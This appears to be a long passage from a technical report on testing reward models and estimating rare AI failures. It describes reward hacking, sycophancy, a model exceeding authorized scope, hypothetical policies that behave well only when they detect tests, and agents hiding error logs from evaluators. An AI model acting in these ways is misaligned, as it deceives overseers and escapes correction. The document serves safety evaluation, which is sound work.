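| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 82% | 18% |

Llama 405B confirmed far fewer of the attacks on the second reward model than people did. One reason may be that the researchers counted its verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses. They also warn that adversarial responses may fool an AI judge. If they had relied on this judge alone, the second reward model would have looked much more robust than it was.

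Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so developers can't test one and assume the result holds for its replacement.

Like an ensemble, the method can miss errors that its reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

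In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to raise the score it gets from a target reward model. The attacker writes an ordinary response, a fixed table replaces each token with another, and the target scores the resulting gibberish. The method uses no second reward model, and it needs no judge to confirm the failure because anyone can see that the text is meaningless.

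The target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Its scores averaged 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and 43.8 for the attack's gibberish. All 800 gibberish responses in the test scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5's answer, so the attack found exceptions in a model that scores nearly all gibberish low.

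### Which failures would a policy find?

A policy that starts out writing fluent English may never come across the gibberish that fooled the Skywork model. The attacker could find it by using a replacement table, which ordinary training doesn't have. Developers with a list of failures therefore need to know which ones their own optimizer is likely to exploit.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with language models that judge answers to mathematics problems. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The researchers defined each such pattern's exposure as how often the starting policy produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. If 2% of a policy's responses follow a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy receives about three undeserved rewards in a training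 step of 256 responses.

The researchers recorded their predictions before training policies against seven judges in 36 runs. In 12 of those runs, the policy exploited a pattern. The first pattern it exploited always had the highest exposure, but was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six runs and the pattern the policy produced most often in only two. Testing the judge alone would have pointed to the wrong pattern in half of the 12 runs.

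A judge's accuracy did not predict how often policies exploited it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in one run.

No policy exploited anything on easy problems. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same problem. When the problem is hard, the fake answer is often the only response to earn a reward, so it has a large effect on the policy. An adversarial test should therefore include scenarios where honest attempts usually fail.

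A major limitation of these results is that the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on data containing the patterns, because it almost never produced them on its own (19 cases in 174,760 responses). In runs without that fine-tuning, no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps. The policy was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges gave only pass or fail verdicts.

In the grid example, the starting policy proposes one region B plan in a thousand, and the reward model always overrates these plans. With 256 plans per step, the exposure is about 0.26. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in their main runs at an exposure below 1.92, so a short run of reinforcement learning might not exploit the reward model's error in region B. The comparison is rough because the grid's reward model gives graded scores. But best-of-n with enough candidates would pick region B plans,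 so low exposure doesn't make a failure safe under every optimizer.

Exposure also predicts only which pattern a policy exploits first. In three of four runs designed to set two patterns against each other, the policy had switched by the end of training to the second pattern, which had low exposure at the start. The judge accepted the second pattern more often, which gave it the advantage once the policy was producing the first nearly all the time.

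### After developers patch a failure

Developers who find a failure usually add it to the training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 adversarial responses with ordinary good ones, marked the adversarial response in each pair as rejected, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, and policies trained against the retrained reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before.

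But the attack's success rate no longer measured coverage. Suppose a reward model has 30 flaws and a search method can reach ten of them. After the developers patch those ten, the search finds nothing, even though 20 remain. It would also find nothing if 2,000 unreachable flaws remained. The original success rate was informative because nobody had adjusted the reward model in response to that attack. How much an empty search implies about undiscovered failures is a separate statistical question.

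Patches can also be narrow. A reward model trained on a thousand examples of bad text without punctuation may learn only to penalize missing punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policies worse, and they suspect the examples were too similar.

Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch in four runs by automatically rejecting one of the patterns. In each run, the policy then exploited a different pattern. Predictions based on exposure were correct about the new pattern in three of the four runs.

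Replaying old attacks is even less informative than repeating the search. *CART* (2026) tested language models, not reward models, first with a fixed set of test cases and then with a search that started from those cases and adapted to each response. The results of the two methods differed most where the fixed cases had produced almost no failures. The original wording looked safe there, but variants of it exposed further weaknesses.

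Developers can keep a test informative by using two searches for failures. They can run the first as often as they like while making repairs. They save the second until the repairs are complete, and give it its own scenarios and, if possible, its own judge. If they then repair failures found by the second search, they'll need a third to find out which failures remain.

### Do benchmark scores predict what optimization does?

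Most developers choosing a reward model look first at its score on a public benchmark, a fixed list of prompts and responses with known right answers. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25% on those. Most of the prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and no earlier benchmark had used.

Its researchers measured how well these scores predict best-of-n results by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. However, best-of-16 is only mild optimization, with a KL divergence of under 2 nats.

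They also ran reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well and raised the average to around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced no improvement because they had been built on a different base model from the policy. The benchmark could therefore identify bad reward models for reinforcement learning but not rank the decent ones.

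An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after training. Developers may have tuned their reward models to that benchmark. *RewardBench 2* raises the same possibility, because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those newly trained for the paper.

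These experiments measured only average performance, and the attacks described above give some idea of what benchmarks leave out. The reward model that rated gibberish above GPT-5's answers had the highest score on RewardBench 2, at 84.1%. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a reward model on adversarial examples, policies could train against it for much longer, but its score on the original RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

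Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for benchmark designs that do better at predicting overoptimization. They report three findings:

- The good and bad responses should differ as little as possible except in correctness. If the correct answers are also longer, a reward model that simply favors length will do well.
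- Each evaluation needs many comparisons across a wide range of good and bad responses.
- The responses should come from a variety of models, because a reward model will meet many kinds of response in use.

Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark to match overoptimization as closely as possible. The designs that correlated extremely highly with overoptimization were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance. The two goals could conflict because a reward model that gave every response the same score would never cause overoptimization, since a policy would have nothing to optimize, but it would also be useless. Kim and colleagues recommend treating the degree of overoptimization as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal.

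### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure that no test looks for can reach users, as happened in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's review.

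The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

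The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its deployment process didn't include a sycophancy evaluation. The company launched the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called that the wrong decision.

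The A/B test lacked the independence from training that an adversarial test requires. Both the training reward and the test depended partly on user approval, so a response that won approval by flattery would have done well in both. More thumbs-up data wouldn't have helped, but searching for responses that users approve of and experts consider harmful might have, as might giving more weight to the testers' unease.

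OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B results look good. Those evaluations should catch a repeat of this failure. OpenAI concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything, so it gives early testers and hands-on use a larger role.

### A shelved release, and tests that a policy can recognize

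In September 2026, internal tests led OpenAI to shelve the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorized.

Public reports don't show whether missing preference data caused the problem with Astra, so the two cases may not be comparable. The ratings may have contained no examples of a model exceeding its authority, or they may equally have contained plenty while another part of training rewarded finishing a task by any available means. The case shows that a developer can find a serious problem before release and act on it, but it isn't evidence about how well anyone's ratings covered the behavior.

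Both of these cases test a finished policy, which may behave well only in tests if it can distinguish them from real use. Tests of a reward model mostly avoid this problem. Suppose a grid policy loosens the safety thresholds in 2% of real plans but never when it detects a test, and it detects 95% of tests. The engineers will then see loosened thresholds in only 0.1% of test plans, a twentieth of the real rate.

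Recognizing a test can also raise a policy's measured failure rate, because the policy may treat an obviously artificial scenario as a game and do things that it would not do in a real control room. The measured rate is therefore unreliable, and the engineers may not be able to tell whether it is too high or too low.

An ordinary reward model gives an input the same score wherever it comes from, so engineers can search for overrated plans without worrying that the model will react to being tested, provided they use the same format as in deployment. But they still need samples from the policy to find out which of those plans it would propose. Exposure estimates, density ratios and overoptimization curves all use such samples, and all can be wrong if the policy behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

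Engineers can reduce the problem by building test scenarios from records of real use and changing them as little as possible. They can also train a classifier to distinguish test scenarios from real ones. If a simple classifier can tell them apart, a capable policy probably can too.

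## What can be inferred about failures nobody has found

When an adversarial search finds no failures, there may be none, or the search may never have reached the region where they occur. To quantify the failures that remain, developers need random samples or an assumption that links the outcomes they have seen to the ones they haven't.

### No failures in n draws

Suppose operators check $n$ plans drawn at random and find no dangerous ones. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 draws, the bound is 0.03%, so the next 10,000 plans could still include about three dangerous ones.

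The draws have to be independent. If the engineers reword 1,000 scenarios ten ways each, they still have only roughly 1,000 independent draws, so the bound is 0.3%.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the plans came from. If that was the rated distribution, the engineers have to multiply the bound by the largest density ratio to cover the optimized policy. A ratio of 500, as in region B, gives 15%. Ye and colleagues cite a training run with an average ratio of $e^{25}$, which makes the product far more than 100%, so it puts no limit on the failure rate. Reducing that product to 1% would take about 22 trillion draws.

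Sampling from the final policy avoids the multiplication. If operators find no failures in 10,000 of its plans, the bound for that policy is 0.03%.

An adversarial search doesn't support such a bound, however many candidates it tries. The search program chooses each candidate based on earlier results, so the candidates aren't independent draws from the policy or any other fixed distribution. A successful search doesn't give a failure rate either. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that an optimizer can find failures too rare to come up in practice and can miss others by searching the wrong kinds of input.

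### Counting kinds of failure

Testing usually turns up some failures, and the engineers then want to know how many kinds are still missing. Suppose operators check 10,000 plans from the final policy and find 30 failures:

| Type of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Too little reserve | 14 |
| Overloaded line | 7 |
| Clash with maintenance | 4 |
| Fuel shortage | 2 |
| Three other types | 1 each |

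The missing mass is the total probability of the types nobody has seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimated it by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of draws. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version that counts only the "interesting" types, which here are the failures. Three types of failure were seen exactly once in 10,000 plans, so the estimated chance that the next plan fails in a new way is about 0.03%.

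This works because each of the 10,000 plans was equally likely to be the last one drawn. Only three of them show a type of failure that appears in no other plan, so the last draw had about a three in 10,000 chance of revealing a new type.

The estimate can be far off in a single sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about $0.61/n$, which for 10,000 draws means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points. The grid engineers can expect a much smaller error because they have only three single sightings. If we treat those three as a Poisson count, a rough 95% upper limit is 0.08%. If they had seen no failures, the estimate would be zero, but the same calculation would give an upper limit of 0.03%, as the rule of three does.

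Software testers use the same method. *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", estimates the chance that the next random input to a program belongs to an undiscovered species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if testing has exposed no errors, this chance is an upper bound on the chance of exposing one. This holds only if an error would show up as a new species. If the grid engineers sorted plans by season, they would count a plan with loosened thresholds as another winter plan rather than a new species.

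The definition of a type matters just as much when the engineers count only failures. If they group the three types seen only once as "other", no type appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero. If they treat every combination of failure, town and hour as its own type, all 30 failures may be unique, and the estimate rises to 0.3%. They should therefore choose the grouping rule before they look at the failures.

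*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on this probability that stays valid however often developers check it during testing. An ordinary bound can fail if developers keep checking it and stop when the result looks favorable. In the paper's experiments, the bound held when a GPT-5.6 Sol judge grouped failures by how developers would mitigate them. It also held under a rule that counted a failure as new if its description wasn't similar enough to any earlier one.

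These estimates hold only if the sampling distribution stays the same. If the engineers fix the reserve problem and retrain the policy, any type of failure may become more or less common, including types nobody has seen yet, so the old count is weak evidence about the new policy. The missing mass also doesn't measure severity. The unseen 0.03% could be wasteful plans or blackouts.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

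For each test query, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a bad response, which they call the query's elicitation probability. This gives them more information from each query, even if no bad response appears. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they forecast how the maximum grows with the number of queries.

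Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line in $\psi$ when $\psi$ is high. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

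Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the top 0.1% at least $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the line continues, the exponent keeps shrinking by a third:

| Queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

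The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which they could calculate without sampling or a judge. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be.

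The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

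The largest extrapolations in the paper covered three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, but they haven't tested that. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they didn't study attackers who adapt.

The method also depends on the ten worst test queries failing for the same sort of reason as the worst query in deployment. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks the grid system to update its software, and only those requests lead it to loosen the thresholds. A test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly include none of them, so the engineers will fit the line to some other kind of failure.

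### Probabilities too small to sample

Another line of research tries to estimate a rare event's probability directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small language models, with one to four layers, would choose a particular token on random inputs from a specified distribution. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these with about 4.3 billion samples, but each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

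Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws from a distribution altered to make the event common and then corrects for the alteration. If the event happens in half of the draws, and each of those draws is 0.0002 times as likely under the original distribution as under the altered one, the event's original probability is 0.5 × 0.0002, or one in 10,000. An adversarial search alone doesn't show how probable a failure is, but it can supply the draws for this estimate if the researchers can calculate this ratio for each draw.

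But estimating a failure's probability by searching for inputs that cause it works only if the search finds some. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest tokens, the search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case, a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random.

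Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that need no examples of the failure. One records the network's internal activations on random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 real activations give more than four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still take extreme values together. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than naive sampling.

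Parulekar and Liu found that this method tends to overestimate the rarest events. Their own estimator was less biased, but when they penalized underestimates heavily, the older method could score better. A bias toward overestimating may be useful for a release decision, where underestimating a disaster is the worse mistake.

### Larger models and whole responses

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete responses from models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They adjusted a model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

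Small changes in wording had a large effect. For one harmful question, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully was about one in a million, but for the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 19%. A test that uses one wording of each question could therefore miss most of the risk. The estimates also depend on an AI judge and on the altered model producing the same kinds of harm as the original. If the altered model rarely produces one of those kinds, the estimate will probably be too low, and the samples will not reveal the error.

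Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into steps. They estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would produce at least 20,000 tokens:

1. They sampled 1,000 random prompts. A tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those responses, keeping only changes that left the response above 878 tokens. A tenth of the resulting responses had at least 1,719.
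3. They repeated this from 1,719 tokens, and a tenth reached 8,118.
4. Starting from 8,118, about a third reached 20,000.

Multiplying the shares from 3,700 responses gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This method works for length because a long response is a step toward a longer one. It would work poorly for the grid if plans showed no sign of growing danger until the thresholds were loose.

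The "random prompts" came from a mathematical procedure, not from users, and a safety filter blocked 73% of them. Using a different procedure changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models, not as failure rates in real use. They checked the method against direct sampling in only four cases and don't claim it is accurate for much rarer events.

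### When the optimizer changes the tail

All these methods estimate the tail of a fixed distribution, but optimization can change that tail enormously. For example, a forecast might correctly give the worst of 10,000 queries a 0.2% chance of producing a bad response under the starting policy. If the reward model scores that response above every alternative, best-of-1,000 will select it whenever it appears among the candidates, so the optimized system will produce it about 88% of the time.

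The engineers could correct for this with best-of-n because they know exactly how selection changes the probabilities, but with reinforcement learning they have to test the trained policy again. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, training can make extreme outputs much more common while barely changing the ordinary outputs that a forecast is based on.

A test environment may differ from real use even without further optimization. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an older OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. This sample is much more representative of real use than invented prompts are. They aimed to detect any new kind of misbehavior that occurs at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 conversations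 with no cases.

The forecasts for 20 known kinds of misbehavior were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, as measured by an AI grader. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors, including this one, seemed to come from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools behaved. Statistical confidence intervals don't account for that kind of error.

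### What would support a claim of safety

Suppose the grid engineers want to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one plan in 10,000 would cause a blackout. They need to freeze the policy and its sampling settings, draw 30,000 independent plans for requests like those in real use, and find no dangerous ones. They also need to know how often operators miss a dangerous plan, and they can measure this by mixing in known examples. If operators catch 80% of the known examples, and unknown dangers are no harder to spot, the engineers need 37,500 plans.

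This may not be enough for a system that runs for years. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a system that carries out 1,000 plans has a 9.5% chance of causing at least one blackout. To show this chance is below 1%, the engineers would need about 375,000 plans, probably too many for operators to check.

They would then have to extrapolate, and show that the extrapolation works on this policy. They could use the first 1,000 plans to forecast how many failures the other 36,500 will contain, and compare the forecast with what operators find. They could also train a test policy to fail at a known, very low rate and check whether their method estimates that rate correctly. Agreement between methods with different assumptions, such as importance sampling and fitting the tail of a distribution, would also help, although both could miss a failure that occurs only in requests neither sampled.

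The engineers also need evidence that real requests and conditions will match the tested ones, and a margin for any difference. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would turn a bound of one in 10,000 into about one in 500. If the engineers later retrain the policy, or have it choose from more candidates, they'll need a new sample.

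## When human raters cannot judge the scenario

To estimate how often operators overlook a dangerous plan, the grid engineers planted dangers that somebody had already recognized. Even if the operators caught every one, the engineers would learn nothing about dangers that no operator would recognize.

The same difficulty affects every earlier measure, since each compares the reward model with a reference judgment. A region can contain thousands of ratings and have a density ratio near 1 even though the ratings are wrong. Raters may lack facts about what happened, or have the facts but be unable to work out the consequences. Their answers may depend on how someone describes the outcome. They may also understand the outcome but want different things from one another.

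### Facts the rater cannot see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze RLHF when the policy has full information about its environment and the evaluator sees only part of what happens. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and $O(s)$ what the evaluator observes of it. The evaluator has a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about which sequence $s'$ produced that observation, and so values $s$ at

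$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

If each sequence always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant. The overestimation error of a sequence is $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and the underestimation error is $\max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$.

The paper defines two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the evaluator and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but is truly worse, because it sacrifices too much to prove what it did. By the main theorem, if RLHF would reject a truly optimal policy and select a suboptimal one, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the optimal one.

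In the paper's example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped after installing the drivers or to have hidden a failed CUDA installation.

| What happened | True value | Value to the evaluator |
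|---|---|---|
| Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. Trying it with normal logging has an average value of 3.5, and human raters estimate that value correctly. Trying it with errors suppressed has an average value of only 3, but raters estimate it at 4.5, so RLHF selects the policy that hides errors.

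This incentive disappears if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure, but so much suspicion can lead RLHF to select a worse policy. If the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure of a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4. RLHF then selects an attempt to install CUDA with any errors left visible, which is worth −2.5 and shows that the agent hid nothing.

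A shortage of ratings can't explain these failures, because Lang and colleagues trained the reward model on all 28 pairs of possible sequences, using the simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities.

Modeling the evaluator's beliefs correctly helps, but some ambiguity can remain. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The feedback determines only an average of the rewards for these two outcomes, so the learned reward for suppressing errors could be far too high. With the correct belief model, training found the best policy in three of four test cases, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. In the other case, the policy still hid errors.

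Engineers can check for hidden facts by giving raters the full record for a random sample of outcomes they have already rated, then counting how often they change their ratings. If raters re-rate 300 region B plans this way and reverse none of their ratings, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that the reversal rate there is below 1%. The test can't reveal facts that nobody recorded.

### Effects too complex to follow

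A mathematician can show someone every line of a proof without enabling them to tell whether it is correct. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat this as a separate problem from missing observations. In their model, a person values an outcome $\xi$ by its features:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega,$$

where $\lambda_\omega$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is present and $R_\omega$ is how much the person likes it. The rating depends on the strengths the person *believes* are present, which may differ from $\lambda$.

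This weakens the earlier remedy in the grid example of pairing plans that keep the safety thresholds intact with plans that loosen them. If operators can't interpret the settings and assume that all thresholds are intact, they will see no difference in thresholds between the plans in any pair. The weight on the thresholds then has no effect on their ratings, just as when no such pairs existed.

Lang and Forré prove that a person's values can be inferred from their feedback if the features they believe are present vary enough to span every combination that can occur. The engineers could therefore add cases in which the effect is obvious, such as simulations that run until the lights go out. But the proof requires a model of what raters believe, and nobody has a complete list of the features people use. Lang and Forré suggest building this model from the internal features of a large pretrained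 network, but this still needs experiments.

Optimization can make outputs harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. RLHF raised the raters' false positive rate by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming, without making the models better at either task.

AI assistance is an obvious remedy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where raters checked 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, and people were more accurate than the AI.

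The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on those harder sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was correct, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was correct, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. The best combination used people who saw the evidence for the 280 sentences and the AI for the rest, and was right 91.3% of the time.

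In a later round, when raters had more practice, evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them perform worse than giving them no help.

A difference between assisted and unassisted ratings therefore shows that assistance changes the ratings, but not that it improves them. Jain and colleagues could tell whether assistance helped or harmed because skilled raters had already established the right answers. Engineers who want to use assisted operators as a reference judge need a similar answer key, built from the hardest plans whose consequences they can establish. They should also include cases where the assistant is wrong and count how many operators follow it.

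### The same outcome in different words

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups how to respond to a disease threatening 600 people. The first group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. The second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options were the same as the first group's, but only 22% chose the certain one.

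*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments that described moral choices in positive and negative terms. In studies that gave each description to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. Knobe (2025) writes in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* that framing research still looks solid, unlike research on priming, the supposed influence of subtle cues on behavior.

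Even the corrected effect could matter under optimization. A shift of 0.22 standard deviations turns an even split into roughly 60/40, which is a gap of 0.4 points under Bradley–Terry. With β at 0.1, that gap makes a favorably worded plan more than 50 times as likely as an identical plan with unfavorable wording. A policy that generates its own summaries could learn to write that a plan keeps 990,000 homes supplied instead of that it cuts off 10,000.

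A difference between groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answer. In the disease problem, the share of people who would change could be anywhere from 50% to 94%, depending on how many would switch against the overall trend. McDonald and colleagues criticize an earlier meta-analysis for treating the group difference as the share of people whose judgment changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers need to test the same people under both descriptions.

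The grid engineers can do this by showing an operator both versions of a plan several days apart, mixed with other plans. If the descriptions are equivalent and the operator's choice reverses, at least one answer is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Equivalence can be hard to establish, since some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200.

### Choices without consequences

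People who rate a hypothetical future don't have to live with their choice. Economists have measured how much this matters by comparing what people say they would pay with what they do pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) found a median ratio of stated to actual payment of 1.35 across 28 studies. A few very large ratios pulled the mean up to 2.60.

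Other reviews report different average overstatements: 21% in Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, a factor of two in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, and a factor of 3.2 in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*.

Reward models learn from comparisons, so if people exaggerated every value by the same factor, the ranking of outcomes would not change. Murphy and colleagues also found less bias when researchers asked people to choose between options. But the bias grew with the amount at stake. Their model predicts that people overstate hardly at all when they state a value of $10, but by a factor of two when they state $32.50, so a stated ratio of 3.25 to 1 would really be about 1.6 to 1. If the bias also differs between kinds of outcome, it can change their ranking.

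All these studies had actual purchases to compare against. Nobody can run the same check on a month-long outage across a continent, or on life several decades from now.

Surveys about future AI give a little evidence on how people rate unfamiliar scenarios. According to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, perceived likelihood had little or no correlation with perceived benefit or risk. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests people weren't simply approving of whatever they expected, but it doesn't show that they pictured the scenarios accurately.

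A questionnaire in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) separates forecasts from preferences. Respondents judge whether human doctors will still manage treatment better than AI systems in 10–20 years, and also say whether they would still want a human doctor. Grid engineers could use the same design to find out whether an operator dislikes a plan's outcome or just doubts that the plan would achieve it.

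### Disagreement and indecision

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The main analysis covered 52 people. On three easy pairs, over 99% of all answers favored the same patient, and individuals gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three divisive pairs, individuals gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time.

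Answers to one pair split 53 to 47. If everyone had been guessing, each person's more common answer would have made up around 60% of their responses. It made up 86%, so most of the split came from real disagreement between people.

That information disappears when developers pool everyone's choices. Under Bradley–Terry, a 53/47 split gives a score gap of about 0.1 points, the same gap that would appear if everyone were nearly indifferent. Developers need repeated ratings from the same people to tell the two cases apart.

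The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions on all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of different people. Even models fitted to simulated answers from a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, so limited data probably explains about half of each person's apparent inconsistency.

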